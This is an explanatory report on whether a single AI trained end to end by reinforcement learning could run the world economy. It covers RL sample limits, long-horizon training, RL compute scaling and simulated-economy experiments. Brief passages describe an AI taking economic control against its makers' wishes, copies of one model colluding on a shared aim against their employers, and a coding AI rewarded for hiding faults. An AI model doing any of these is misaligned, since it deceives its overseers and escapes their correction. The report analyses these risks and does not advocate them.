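# Whether a Single AI Trained End to End by Reinforcement Learning Could Run the World Economy

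## What the claim says and how its meanings differ

People who discuss how advanced AI might come to hold economic power disagree about whether a single AI, trained end to end by reinforcement learning, could run the world economy. Reinforcement learning (RL) is, roughly, training by scored trial and error. Sceptics think a lone system of this kind is an unlikely route to AI that transforms the economy, while their opponents think one network could plausibly end up in charge. The dispute has no founding paper and is spread across technical reports, forum exchanges, economics papers and recent trials of AI agents. Participants often use the same words to mean different things.

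Part of the worry predates AI. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Hanson adds that most scholars today do not expect unregulated firms to grow so large. He draws the parallel while discussing Eric Drexler's AI services model, which describes advanced AI as many task-specific systems rather than one general agent.

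### Learning from a score

Suppose a program sets the price of umbrellas in a small shop, which pays $4 for each one. On an average day the shop would sell ten at $8, eight at $10 or five at $12, for profits of $40, $48 and $40. The program starts with none of this information. At first it picks each price a third of the time and earns an average of about $42.67 a day. A day at $10 beats that average by $5.33, so the training procedure makes the program a little more likely to pick $10 again. A day at $8 or $12 falls $2.67 short, so those prices become a little less likely. After enough days the program charges $10 nearly always, although nobody told it the right price or wrote down how demand responds to price. Luck can mislead it if it has too few days to learn from. If nine people paid $12 on one wet day, the profit would be $72, and a program trained only on that day would settle on the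 wrong price.

The profit here is the reward, the numerical score on which the training depends. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour from its experience of its environment. An episode is one scored trial, from a starting state to the point where the outcome is clear. A single day would do as an episode if days were independent of one another, but cheap umbrellas on Monday may leave the rack empty for Saturday's storm. The shop therefore does better to score a whole season and have the program maximise the total

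G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first day's profit, r₂ the second day's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later profit counts. One of the simplest training rules then changes the program's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, after each season:

change in weights = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the program picks price a in situation s, such as a rainy Friday with six umbrellas left. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make that pick more likely. b is the average total so far, and α is a small number that keeps each step short. If a season's total is above average, the update makes the program more likely to choose the same prices in the same situations, and if it is below average, less likely.

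If the shop learns its profit only when the season closes, the program has just one profit figure by which to judge ninety prices. Researchers call the problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward "credit assignment". The rule above handles it crudely, by giving all ninety prices the same credit and relying on many seasons to separate the good choices from the lucky ones.

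Unlike older planning methods, RL can do all this without equations for the shop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares it with dynamic programming, the standard way of calculating a best plan. Dynamic programming needs the formula for the reward and the rules by which one situation turns into the next, whereas RL needs only samples of what happened: a situation, an action, a reward, and the next situation. But learning from samples approaches the best plan more slowly and with weaker guarantees, and the algorithms can settle on a poor plan without giving any sign of it.

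*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a field experiment in which an RL system set real prices on an online retail platform, the first such experiment its authors knew of. Choosing the reward took some research even for a shop. The authors found that revenue, which most earlier work had used as the reward, worked less well than a measure called the difference of revenue conversion rates.

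### Networks, copies and end-to-end training

For all but the simplest tasks, the program will be a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Once training stops, the weights can be stored in a file, and whoever has the file can run as many copies of the network as the available computers allow. All the copies start with the same skills and tendencies, but each can have its own instructions, records and employer. A million copies can therefore be counted as one system or as a million, and the difference matters later in this report.

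Before RL, large networks are usually pretrained, which means they learn to predict large amounts of existing text or other data. They pick up much of what people have written down, and RL then builds on that knowledge. Silver and Sutton, both prominent RL researchers, give the example of AlphaProof, a program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of experience to overtake human data as the main source of improvement.

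The phrase "end to end" describes how much of a system the training adjusts at once. An engineer could build the shop's program from three parts: a demand forecaster, a stock controller and a price setter, each built and tested separately. End-to-end training instead uses one procedure to adjust the whole system based on its final result, in this case profit. The advantage, according to Glasmachers (2017) in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, is that every learning step is directed at the final goal, and nobody has to invent an intermediate target for each part. The drawback is that nothing makes a given part of the network forecast demand, even if the designer intended it to.

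End-to-end training can also take far longer than training the parts separately. Glasmachers stacked small identical modules, each of which learns its task easily when alone, and trained the stack as a whole. The effort grew roughly tenfold with each added module, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to finish within a billion update steps. He designed the task to expose this problem, and he says his general claim about the method's limits remains unproven. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) gives a more practical example, a driving system in which one module finds vehicles by camera, another finds them by radar and a third combines the two. The paper shows that for some problems end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than the modular design. However, end-to-end training needs no labels for the separate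 parts.

Taken literally, "trained end to end by reinforcement learning" would rule out pretraining, since predicting text is a different target from the final one, and hardly any modern system would qualify. The more useful reading allows pretraining first, as long as the last and decisive stage trains the whole network on the final result.

### What "single" and "run" can mean

"Single" may mean one trained network, with one set of weights, however many copies of it are at work. It may also mean one agent whose parts all serve the same aim, or one owner. A system can be single in one sense but not another. Two rival shops can rent the same network and use it to undercut each other, so the same weights are used for opposed aims. One company can own a dozen unrelated networks. An agent with a single aim could contain many networks, much as a firm contains many people.

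"Run" is even vaguer. An AI that advises every finance minister has influence, but the ministers decide. An AI that sets tax rates or interest rates makes some decisions but leaves firms and households to choose what to make and buy. A system that allocated every resource would decide much more, including how much steel each factory receives and how many umbrellas each shop gets. "Run" can also mean that AI does most of the work while people or many separate firms still make the decisions.

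"Single" has three senses here and "run" has four, which makes twelve possible claims. Some would surprise few people, such as the claim that one company might own a model that advises most governments. The dispute is about the claims in which a single network, or a single agent, holds decision-making power that nobody else can easily take back.

Two terms from the wider literature help distinguish these meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first, "singleton", for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be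 a singleton. So could a world with no central office in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures had come to hold the same values. A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Some later writers use the word more narrowly. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2022) uses "singleton" to mean a single artificial superintelligence that dominates the planet. Bostrom's wider sense is better here because it separates who holds power from what kind of thing holds it. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives a useful test, which is that humanity amounts to a singleton when it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His forecast concerns political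 order over the very long run and does not particularly support any way of training a network.

"Transformative AI" is defined by the size of its effect. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could perform, at about the cost of human labour, tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or a technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of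 the transition. His colleague Muehlhauser later wrote, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

Karnofsky's definition doesn't require a single system, or one that is in charge. Thousands of separate programs could together transform the economy while competing with one another, and AI could do most of the world's paid work without deciding what that work was for. The two slogans that began the dispute are therefore compatible. A single RL system may be an unlikely route to transformative AI, and one network may still end up in charge after transformative AI arrives another way.

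### Two readings of the claim

The strong reading, the **trained-for-it claim**, is that one network learns to run the economy by being rewarded for the economy's results. The reward would be based on something like growth, employment or measured welfare. The network would gain its skill by acting on the economy, or on a substitute for it, over many rounds and having its weights adjusted based on the outcomes.

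Silver and Sutton come closest to the claim. Their list of possible reward signals includes profit, productivity, income and "economic indicators", and they mention an argument that optimising even one such signal very effectively may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence. But they are writing about how agents become capable, and they do not propose putting one in charge of an economy. They also grant that pursuing a single signal does not, on its face, give people an AI they can steer, so they suggest a reward that users help to shape.

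In the weak reading, the **put-in-charge claim**, one network is trained on other tasks and later comes to control the economy. Those tasks might be writing software, answering customers and managing projects, with no reward that depended on national output. People might give the network control through one deliberate decision or a long series of small ones, or it might take control against its makers' wishes, as in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, in which a company trains one model on many tasks with human feedback.

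The trained-for-it claim requires that training on the economy's own results make the network competent at running an economy. The put-in-charge claim requires only that training produce a network useful enough for people to give it authority, or capable enough to acquire it. This second claim is mostly about institutions, and it could come true even if the network ran the economy badly. Evidence that nobody could train the umbrella program up to the scale of the world therefore counts heavily against the trained-for-it claim but may not weaken the put-in-charge claim.

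### Four test cases

**A planning bureau that solves equations.** A state bureau lists what every factory can make and from what inputs, writes down an objective, and computes the best plan. The bureau is a single owner with a single aim, and it runs the economy in the full sense of allocating every resource. But nothing in it learns from reward, so it satisfies neither reading. Where the equations are available, RL may have little to offer. Rawat used several methods to solve a textbook model of an economy in which one representative household decides how much to consume and save. Dynamic programming took 13.8 seconds and scored 45.86. One standard RL method took 32.9 seconds to score 45.82, and another took almost ten minutes to score 45.17. RL is useful when nobody can write the equations down or solve them exactly. An RL system in charge of every resource would still face some of the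 bureau's difficulties, above all finding out what each factory can do.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) used RL to train a tax-setting planner and a population of workers together in a simulation. The workers choose how to earn, and their reward depends on their after-tax income and the labour they put in. The planner's reward is a measure of the whole society's welfare. According to the project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner sets one schedule of rates and brackets for everyone, using a network that observes all public information, including each worker's position, income and resources. The workers learn to avoid tax by shifting income between periods, and the planner has to deal with this.

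This case has the form of the trained-for-it claim, since a network is rewarded for the economy's result. But the planner falls short of running the economy, because it sets a policy and the workers decide the rest. The economy is also very small. In the best-known version, four workers gather materials, trade and build. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a companion paper, calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies for real policymaking. The case is therefore evidence about the strong reading, but only at a very small scale.

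A million copies of one language model could do most of the work in the economy while working for rival firms. The copies would share one set of weights, but each would follow its own employer's instructions. If they really do serve their employers, nobody has been put in charge and the economy has no singleton, whatever the market share of the model's developer. But if the copies share an aim that came with the weights, and act on it together when it conflicts with their instructions, Bostrom's remark that common values alone could constitute an agency applies. The copies would then be one agent spread over many firms, though no owner had decided on it. Counting networks can't show which of these is the case, so the copies' behavior has to be tested by experiment.

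Many people who hear the claim picture **one agent that owns every firm**. This case satisfies "single" and "run" in nearly every sense, but it doesn't settle which reading of the claim is true, because the agent might have learned from the economy's results or have trained as a programmer's assistant and then bought everything. The agent is also not necessarily a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which requires that no rival be able to check it. An owner depends on courts to enforce its titles, and a government that could tax the agent, break it up or seize its shares would still be such a rival.

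### The premises

The case against a single system rests on five premises:

1. The whole economy supplies too few scored trials for a system to learn from.
2. No simulation or smaller enterprise is an adequate place to practise running the whole.
3. No single planner can gather the knowledge that running an economy requires.
4. No reward that anyone can specify captures what people want from an economy.
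5. Many separate systems will arrive before a single general one, and will stay ahead of it.

The case in favour rests on three:

6. Skills that a network learns on parts of the economy carry over to the whole.
7. Unified systems outperform divided ones.
8. Competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI.

The premises do not all bear on the same reading of the claim. Premises 1 and 2 are about training and count against only the trained-for-it claim, unless premise 6 is true and practice on the parts is enough. Premises 3 and 4 apply to any system that has to allocate resources well, however it was trained. Premise 5 contains two predictions, and a person can accept one without the other. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, agrees that separate services will probably come first but expects a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once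 someone can build it. Premise 8 differs in kind from the rest because people under competitive pressure may hand decisions to a system that is merely cheaper or faster than they are.

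## Whether the economy offers enough trials to learn from

A program that learns from a score needs many scores, and the world economy produces very few. Sceptics of the trained-for-it claim see this as the most basic objection. How serious it is depends on how much a program can learn from each score, which can be calculated fairly exactly using the mathematics of RL.

### What delay and noise do to a score

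The umbrella shop's update is an estimate, from a single season, of a more general formula, the policy-gradient rule. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, it reads:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (G − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the program's weights, and J(θ) is the average total reward a program with those weights would earn. ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that average fastest. The brackets contain the terms of the shop's update, summed over every action in an episode, and E means the average over all possible episodes.

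Nobody can run every possible episode, so the training procedure averages over the ones it has. The error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Delay makes this worse, because G mixes the effect of each action with everything else that happened before the score arrived. Suppose the shop wants to learn the best price for the first Saturday of the season, which earns $8 more than the usual price. Each day's profit varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $15. If the shop sees that Saturday's profit separately, and already knows what the usual price earns, it needs about 14 seasons before the $8 difference equals two standard errors, a common rough threshold for taking an effect seriously. If it sees only the season's total, which includes the chance variation of all ninety days, the standard deviation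 rises to about $142 and the shop needs about 1,270 seasons.

The same difficulty is greater with national growth figures. Suppose that a country's growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to policy, and that a new policy adds 0.1 points. After n years, the standard error of average growth is 2/√n. The effect reaches two standard errors when 2 × 2/√n = 0.1, which gives n = 1,600. The country would have to keep the policy for 1,600 years for its effect to stand out this clearly, even if the planner knew exactly what average growth would have been without it.

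Pooling data from 195 countries cuts the wait to about eight years, but only if their growth rates are independent and every government lets the system experiment. Growth rates are not independent, because shocks such as the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 hit most countries at once. Even a weak correlation between them removes most of the gain, as these illustrative figures show.

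| Setting | Effect on growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 0.1 points | 1,600 |
| One country | 1 point | 16 |
| 195 independent countries | 0.1 points | 8 |
| 195 countries with a correlation of 0.1, all adopting the policy | 0.1 points | about 170 |
| The same 195 countries, half of them adopting it | 0.1 points | about 30 |

If only half the countries adopt a policy, a shock that hits both halves equally cancels out when they are compared. But the comparison works only if the policy doesn't affect the countries that haven't adopted it, and trade and migration make that doubtful. An agent running the whole world economy would also need to learn what happens when every country adopts a policy, and then there would be no countries without the policy to compare against.

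The second row of the table is a point in RL's favour. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a planner could learn to avoid disasters fairly quickly from growth figures. It would take much longer to learn the small improvements that make up most of economic policy. Better forecasting would shorten the wait. If economists could predict half the variance in growth, the planner could put that forecast into the baseline b, and 1,600 years would become 800. A planner can also vary several policies at once and estimate the effect of each, but it can't estimate more effects than it has observations.

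Games are far better suited to trial-and-error learning than the economy is. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games to copy, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, and the next began from an empty board. A complete set of annual growth figures for 195 countries since 1960 would have fewer than 13,000 entries, and an AI learning from them would not have made any of the decisions behind them.

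### Loosemore's forecast

Richard Loosemore, who works on AI safety, thought that RL would fail long before it reached anything as complicated as an economy. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he grants that RL works where the reward is clear and the behaviour is fairly short and simple. But he disputes the assumption, which he finds throughout the literature on AI risk, that RL could control an intelligent system at the top level. He argues that clear rewards are almost impossible to find at that level, and that one course of action can take years.

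Loosemore gives the example of a student who lives on very little through college and years later gets a good job. A learner that simply strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward would have to connect the frugal living to the job across a decade. It would also have to try that behaviour by chance first. A student facing a hard equation could apply the right theorem, drive home for a sandwich or sing on the table, and he finds it absurd to suppose that past rewards alone would lead the student to the theorem.

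In his account, this had already happened in psychology. The behaviourists of the 1930s tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and whenever a case was too hard they added something to the theory, such as a memory of past actions that the mind could review. By the 1960s the theory's explanations relied entirely on these additions, and most psychologists dropped it.

Loosemore predicted that RL's need for computing power would grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He wrote that balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, and Go takes tens of thousands of processor cores. He expected an artificial rat that could get by in the real world to need more processing power than the whole planet had. Learning to cook a meal, he wrote, would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster, and a system as clever as Winnie the Pooh would require converting every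 molecule in the universe into a computer.

The forecast has failed badly. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot that learned to cross uneven ground with about twenty minutes of training on a single workstation graphics card. A rat can do much more than walk, but the training used nowhere near a planet's worth of processors. Reinforcement learning has also become a standard stage in training language models, which now write software and prove theorems.

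A narrower version of Loosemore's argument has held up better. The robot's network practised on thousands of simulated robots at once, and the language models first learned from a large share of what people have written, so neither learned by trying random behaviour in the world until something earned a reward. Loosemore would probably call this extra machinery, and it matters a great deal for a planner because someone has to supply it. Systems that rely on it can still count as RL. As a reader replied beneath his essay, the simplest form of RL predicts future reward and takes the action with the highest prediction, and any method of prediction will do.

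### Planning over long horizons

In November 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a more careful argument about long-term decisions in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people at programming, engineering and parts of science, and, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI able to plan over years. But they doubt that such a planner would have much of an advantage over people helped by AI systems that have short-term goals. They ask the reader to imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI.

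Part of Barak and Edelman's case concerns the difficulty of training a system on long-term rewards. Suppose a system receives a reward only after a series of steps, and at every step it may make a mistake from which it cannot recover. Its chance of receiving the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step carries a 1% chance of such a mistake, the system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Chess is easier because the rules allow few moves and a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in a real economy. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, even if people later use those systems for long projects.

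This calculation overstates the problem because it assumes a fixed rate of fatal mistakes, and a system that starts with some competence makes fewer of them. If one step in 10,000 is fatal, the system completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. The planner also gets a growth figure every year, even when no task has been finished, and its main difficulty is that the figure is noisy.

Barak and Edelman also argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage fades further ahead, and eventually no model does better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned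 three times as much. If they are right, even endless training would not produce a planner far better than people, because so little about the distant future can be predicted.

Commenters on the essay criticized its Swedish figures. One pointed out that firms also choose executives for experience and for abilities that the test does not measure, so a moderate average score is weak evidence about the value of intelligence. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. Another commenter rejected the comparison with weather, arguing that the atmosphere's starting state soon stops mattering, whereas technology and wealth have accumulated over long periods without settling at a fixed level, so a planner's early advantage could last and grow. The essay's authors replied that a simple rule captures the predictable trend best and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise.

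The commenter is right that economies accumulate, which makes good long-term decisions more valuable but no easier to learn by trial. A country that chooses its school system well may benefit for fifty years, but it has to wait much of that time for its growth figures to show that the choice was good.

Much of the thread was about how far developers would go in training systems on distant outcomes. Barak expected long-running AI to consist of parts that each make progress people can understand. He wrote that a self-driving car might one day drive from New York to Los Angeles, but it would do so as a series of short legs. He thought nobody would train it by repeatedly sending it on the whole trip and rewarding it only for reaching Los Angeles.

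One commenter replied that if developers did train that way, the result would depend on how much end-to-end training they used. A system that first learned to take small, human-like steps, and then got a little end-to-end training on whether it reached the goal, would mostly take the same kinds of steps more competently. With enough end-to-end training, the commenter expected "novel behaviors that can be scarier", though this might take a very large amount of computing. The commenter therefore thought a strong form of end-to-end training was possible in principle, but left open whether anyone would pay for it.

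Developers may have a reason to pay for some training over longer horizons. Another comment imagines a company that scores its programming AI by what users report in the first hour after release. This rewards the AI for hiding faults for an hour. Once the company notices, it will be tempted to score the code on later complaints as well, and each such correction lengthens the horizon. The commenter's self-described wild guess was a 40% chance that this kind of tampering becomes a significant problem under roughly current methods. The incentive to correct the scoring probably weakens as the horizon grows, because a company that waits a year for each score gets far fewer scores and will have replaced the model before most of them arrive.

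Other commenters thought the emphasis on training horizons was misplaced. Language models learn a good deal about slow processes from predicting the next word, because people have written at length about wars, careers and business cycles. On this view, most long-term planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant events, and a network can practise those pieces without waiting for the events to happen.

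### What RL costs for language models

When Barak and Edelman were writing, RL had achieved little outside games and simple settings. That changed in 2024 with o1, a language model that OpenAI trained by RL to reason at length before answering. Developers reward such models mainly for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much more computing power for RL improves a model's performance, largely from charts that OpenAI had published. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting o1 reason for a hundred times longer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times more computing power for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculated, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL would take ten thousand times more computing power. The training curves for o1 and its successor o3 fitted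 this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

Ord then estimated that RL alone would need about a millionfold increase in computation to match the improvement from one GPT model to the next. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as its predecessor. Earlier estimates equate that increase with a thousandfold increase in reasoning time, and RL needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning time for the same improvement.

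RL had still been worth scaling up, because developers started from so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total computation used in training. By July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord attributed RL's inefficiency to how little information it provides: a model learns something from every word in pretraining, but in RL it may get a single score for a long chain of reasoning. He estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation.

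These exchange rates are rough because they depend heavily on one company's charts, some without numbers on the computing axis, and on a test where no score can exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports more controlled experiments, which used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off, so more computation alone eventually stops helping, but a better training method can raise that level.

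Ord expected the RL gains that need little computation to run out soon, so that adding computation would then bring slower progress. AI agents have nevertheless continued to improve quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated agents by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. The best agent then managed a little under an hour, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress shows that RL's heavy use of computation has not kept agents to short tasks, but it doesn't refute Ord's estimates of how much computation RL alone needs, because better methods, longer reasoning and stronger base models also contributed.

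A programming task that takes a person a day is still a favourable case for RL, because tests can score the code within minutes and thousands of copies of the agent can attempt the task from the same starting point. The agent may also finish it in much less than a day. A planner cannot speed up an economy in this way, because people still need years to build factories and bring up children.

### Learning from fewer trials

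Defenders of the trained-for-it claim can accept this arithmetic but deny that the planner has to start from nothing. Pretraining gives a network much of what economists already know. In the earlier example, if the network begins with an estimate of a policy's effect that is typically wrong by 0.1 percentage points, that estimate is as informative as 400 years of growth figures from one country. Economists can reach such estimates without waiting centuries because they also study towns, firms and households, of which there are millions.

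RL also has a standard way to shorten delays. The training procedure can fit a second predictor, the value function V(s), which estimates how much reward is still to come from situation s. It can then judge an action almost at once by

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. If the shop sells its last umbrellas cheaply on Monday, V drops because the rack is empty before Saturday's storm, and the program learns of its mistake on Monday evening. An economic planner could treat school attendance or factory orders in the same way, as early signs of later growth.

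But V is itself a forecast, and only later results can show whether it is right. A planner whose value function overrates attendance will quickly learn to fill classrooms even if the students learn nothing. Discounting reduces the noise from distant years, but it also gives the planner little incentive to improve outcomes in those years. With γ at 0.9 a year, growth twenty years from now counts about 12% as much as growth today.

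A network can also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from its actions, and then practise on those predictions. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues trained a program this way, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. But Minecraft's rules never change, and the program could play for as long as it needed to learn them. Practice on a simulated economy can replace real trials only where the simulation behaves like the real economy, whether a network learned the simulation or people wrote it by hand.

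In their case for learning from experience, Silver and Sutton argue that a system which only imitates people will struggle to go beyond what people know. They think future agents should learn from continuous streams of experience that last for months or years, unlike today's short conversations. A health agent, for example, might follow a person's sleep and exercise over many months and adapt its advice to the results. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach. That shows confidence in the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea works for economies.

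An agent running the world economy would have only one stream of results to learn from, and the most important results would arrive slowly. The health agent in their example, by contrast, could have a million users, each with a separate stream of results, and what it learned from one could help the others. AlphaProof had a similar advantage, since a computer could check millions of its proofs.

Prior knowledge, value functions and world models all make a competent AI planner more plausible. They give less support to the trained-for-it claim, because a planner that relied on them would get little of its skill from being rewarded for the economy's results. It would be closer to a network that learned elsewhere and then took charge. In the example above, ten years of one country's growth would add ten observations to a starting estimate already worth 400 observations.

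## Whether simulations and small businesses can stand in for the whole economy

If the world economy provides too few trials, a planner might practise in a simulation or a small business and take charge of the real economy only once it is competent. A simulated economy can run millions of times, and nobody loses a job when a policy fails there. A small business is real and produces results every day. But either kind of practice helps only if what works there also works in the economy as a whole.

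### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist*, the tax experiment described earlier, was an early attempt to give a planner this kind of practice. In its best-known version, four workers share a 25-by-25 grid, and a larger version has ten workers on a 40-by-40 grid. The workers sell one another wood and stone for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which stays fixed throughout the episode. Every action takes some labour, which reduces the worker's reward, and each extra coin adds less to the reward than the one before.

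An episode consists of ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5%, and at the end of the year the simulation shares out the revenue equally. Like a real tax authority, the planner cannot see how skilled the workers are. Its task contains one optimisation inside another:

choose τ to maximise W(τ, π*(τ))

Here τ is the set of tax rates, π*(τ) is what the workers do once they have adapted to those rates, and W is the resulting social welfare.

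Training the planner and the workers at once is unstable, because every change in the tax rates changes the workers' rewards. Early in training, the planner tries rates almost at random. If it taxes away nearly all income, working takes effort but earns almost nothing, so the workers learn to do nothing. The researchers avoided this by training in two phases. In the first, the workers learned without taxes while the penalty for working rose gradually to its full level. In the second, they faced nearly random taxes, capped at 10% at first, and the cap rose as training went on. By the time the planner began to optimise in earnest, the workers could respond sensibly to a wide range of rates. The second phase lasted a billion steps, or about ten million tax years of 100 steps each.

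The researchers compared the learned taxes with no tax at all, with a schedule adapted from the US federal income tax of 2018, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula gives the best rates for a simplified economy in which each person makes a single decision. In a simulation of that kind of economy with 100 workers, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula. On the grid with four workers, it beat the formula by about 8% on a measure of total welfare that gives extra weight to the poor, and by about 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

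The formula did worse on the grid because it treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. When the planner raises the rate on the best builder, that worker buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest workers, who live by gathering, earn less. The formula also needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax. An ordinary statistical analysis of the simulated tax records gave about 0.87, but the researchers tried many values, found that the formula worked best with about 3, and used that value in the comparison. An economist who relied on the records would therefore have set the wrong taxes, even though the simulation had only four people and the records were complete.

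The authors assumed fully rational workers, and they want future versions to fit real data and to work despite differences between simulation and reality. Their experiment shows how much such differences could matter. On maps divided by water, the learned tax schedule depended on which workers could reach the wood, and the authors could give no intuitive explanation of the rates. They take the schedule's dependence on the map as evidence that the method adapts to its circumstances, but it is less encouraging for a planner meant for use outside the simulation, because rates that suit one small map may be wrong for the next.

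### Larger simulated economies

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) later added more kinds of learner in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated economy has 100 people who work and consume, ten firms that each make a different good, and a government. Each step represents three months. The people choose an employer, their hours and what to buy; the firms set prices and wages; and the government sets taxes. The simulation rations goods that run short, whereas many textbook models assume that prices always balance supply and demand.

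Curry and colleagues report that training such an economy often fails when everyone learns independently. Suppose a firm, exploring at random, charges the highest possible price and pays no wages. Its workers earn no money and cannot afford the product, so they learn to stop working and stop buying. The firm then sells nothing at any price it tries, so it has no evidence that a lower price would help. Training can settle in this state, with no production or consumption. Independent learning is difficult because each learner's best action depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing.

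Their remedy extends the staged training of *The AI Economist*. Consumers learn first, while prices and wages stay fixed. The range of possible prices and wages then widens, so consumers experience many combinations before any firm starts to learn. The government joins last, also gradually. In some versions, foreign buyers also purchase part of each firm's output, so a firm with an absurd price still sells something.

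Training in these stages converged, but such an economy can have several stable outcomes, and which one it reaches may depend on the starting behaviour and the learning algorithm. In one set of runs, the firms raised prices and cut wages as soon as they began to learn, and consumers ended up worse off. A government trained in that economy would have learned to manage powerful firms, and it might do badly in an economy that had the same equations but reached a different stable outcome.

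*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on size. It simulates up to 10,000 households, with starting conditions drawn from a 2022 survey of American household finances, but a single firm represents all of industry and makes only one good. In a test with 100 households, independent learning kept the economy going for an average of 163 years out of a possible 300. A method that treats the households as a crowd lasted 293 years and scored more than three times as high on welfare. With 10,000 households, however, only two of the seven RL methods produced a reportable result, and independent learning was one of them. Independent learning therefore does not always fail, and the better methods may need too much computation when the population is large.

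*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest of these simulators. Users can assemble an economy from eleven types of participant, including households that age and retire, competing and monopolistic firms, commercial banks, a tax authority, a central bank and a pension authority. In one comparison, a single RL method controlled all three public authorities, and the simulated economy lasted only five years. With language models in the same three roles, it lasted seven. With only a central bank, which followed a standard formula for interest rates, it lasted 73. With Saez's formula for taxes and RL for the other two authorities, it lasted 79. This last run used a different RL algorithm from the five-year run, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the tax formula, but the result is evidence against simply giving a learning system control of every policy.

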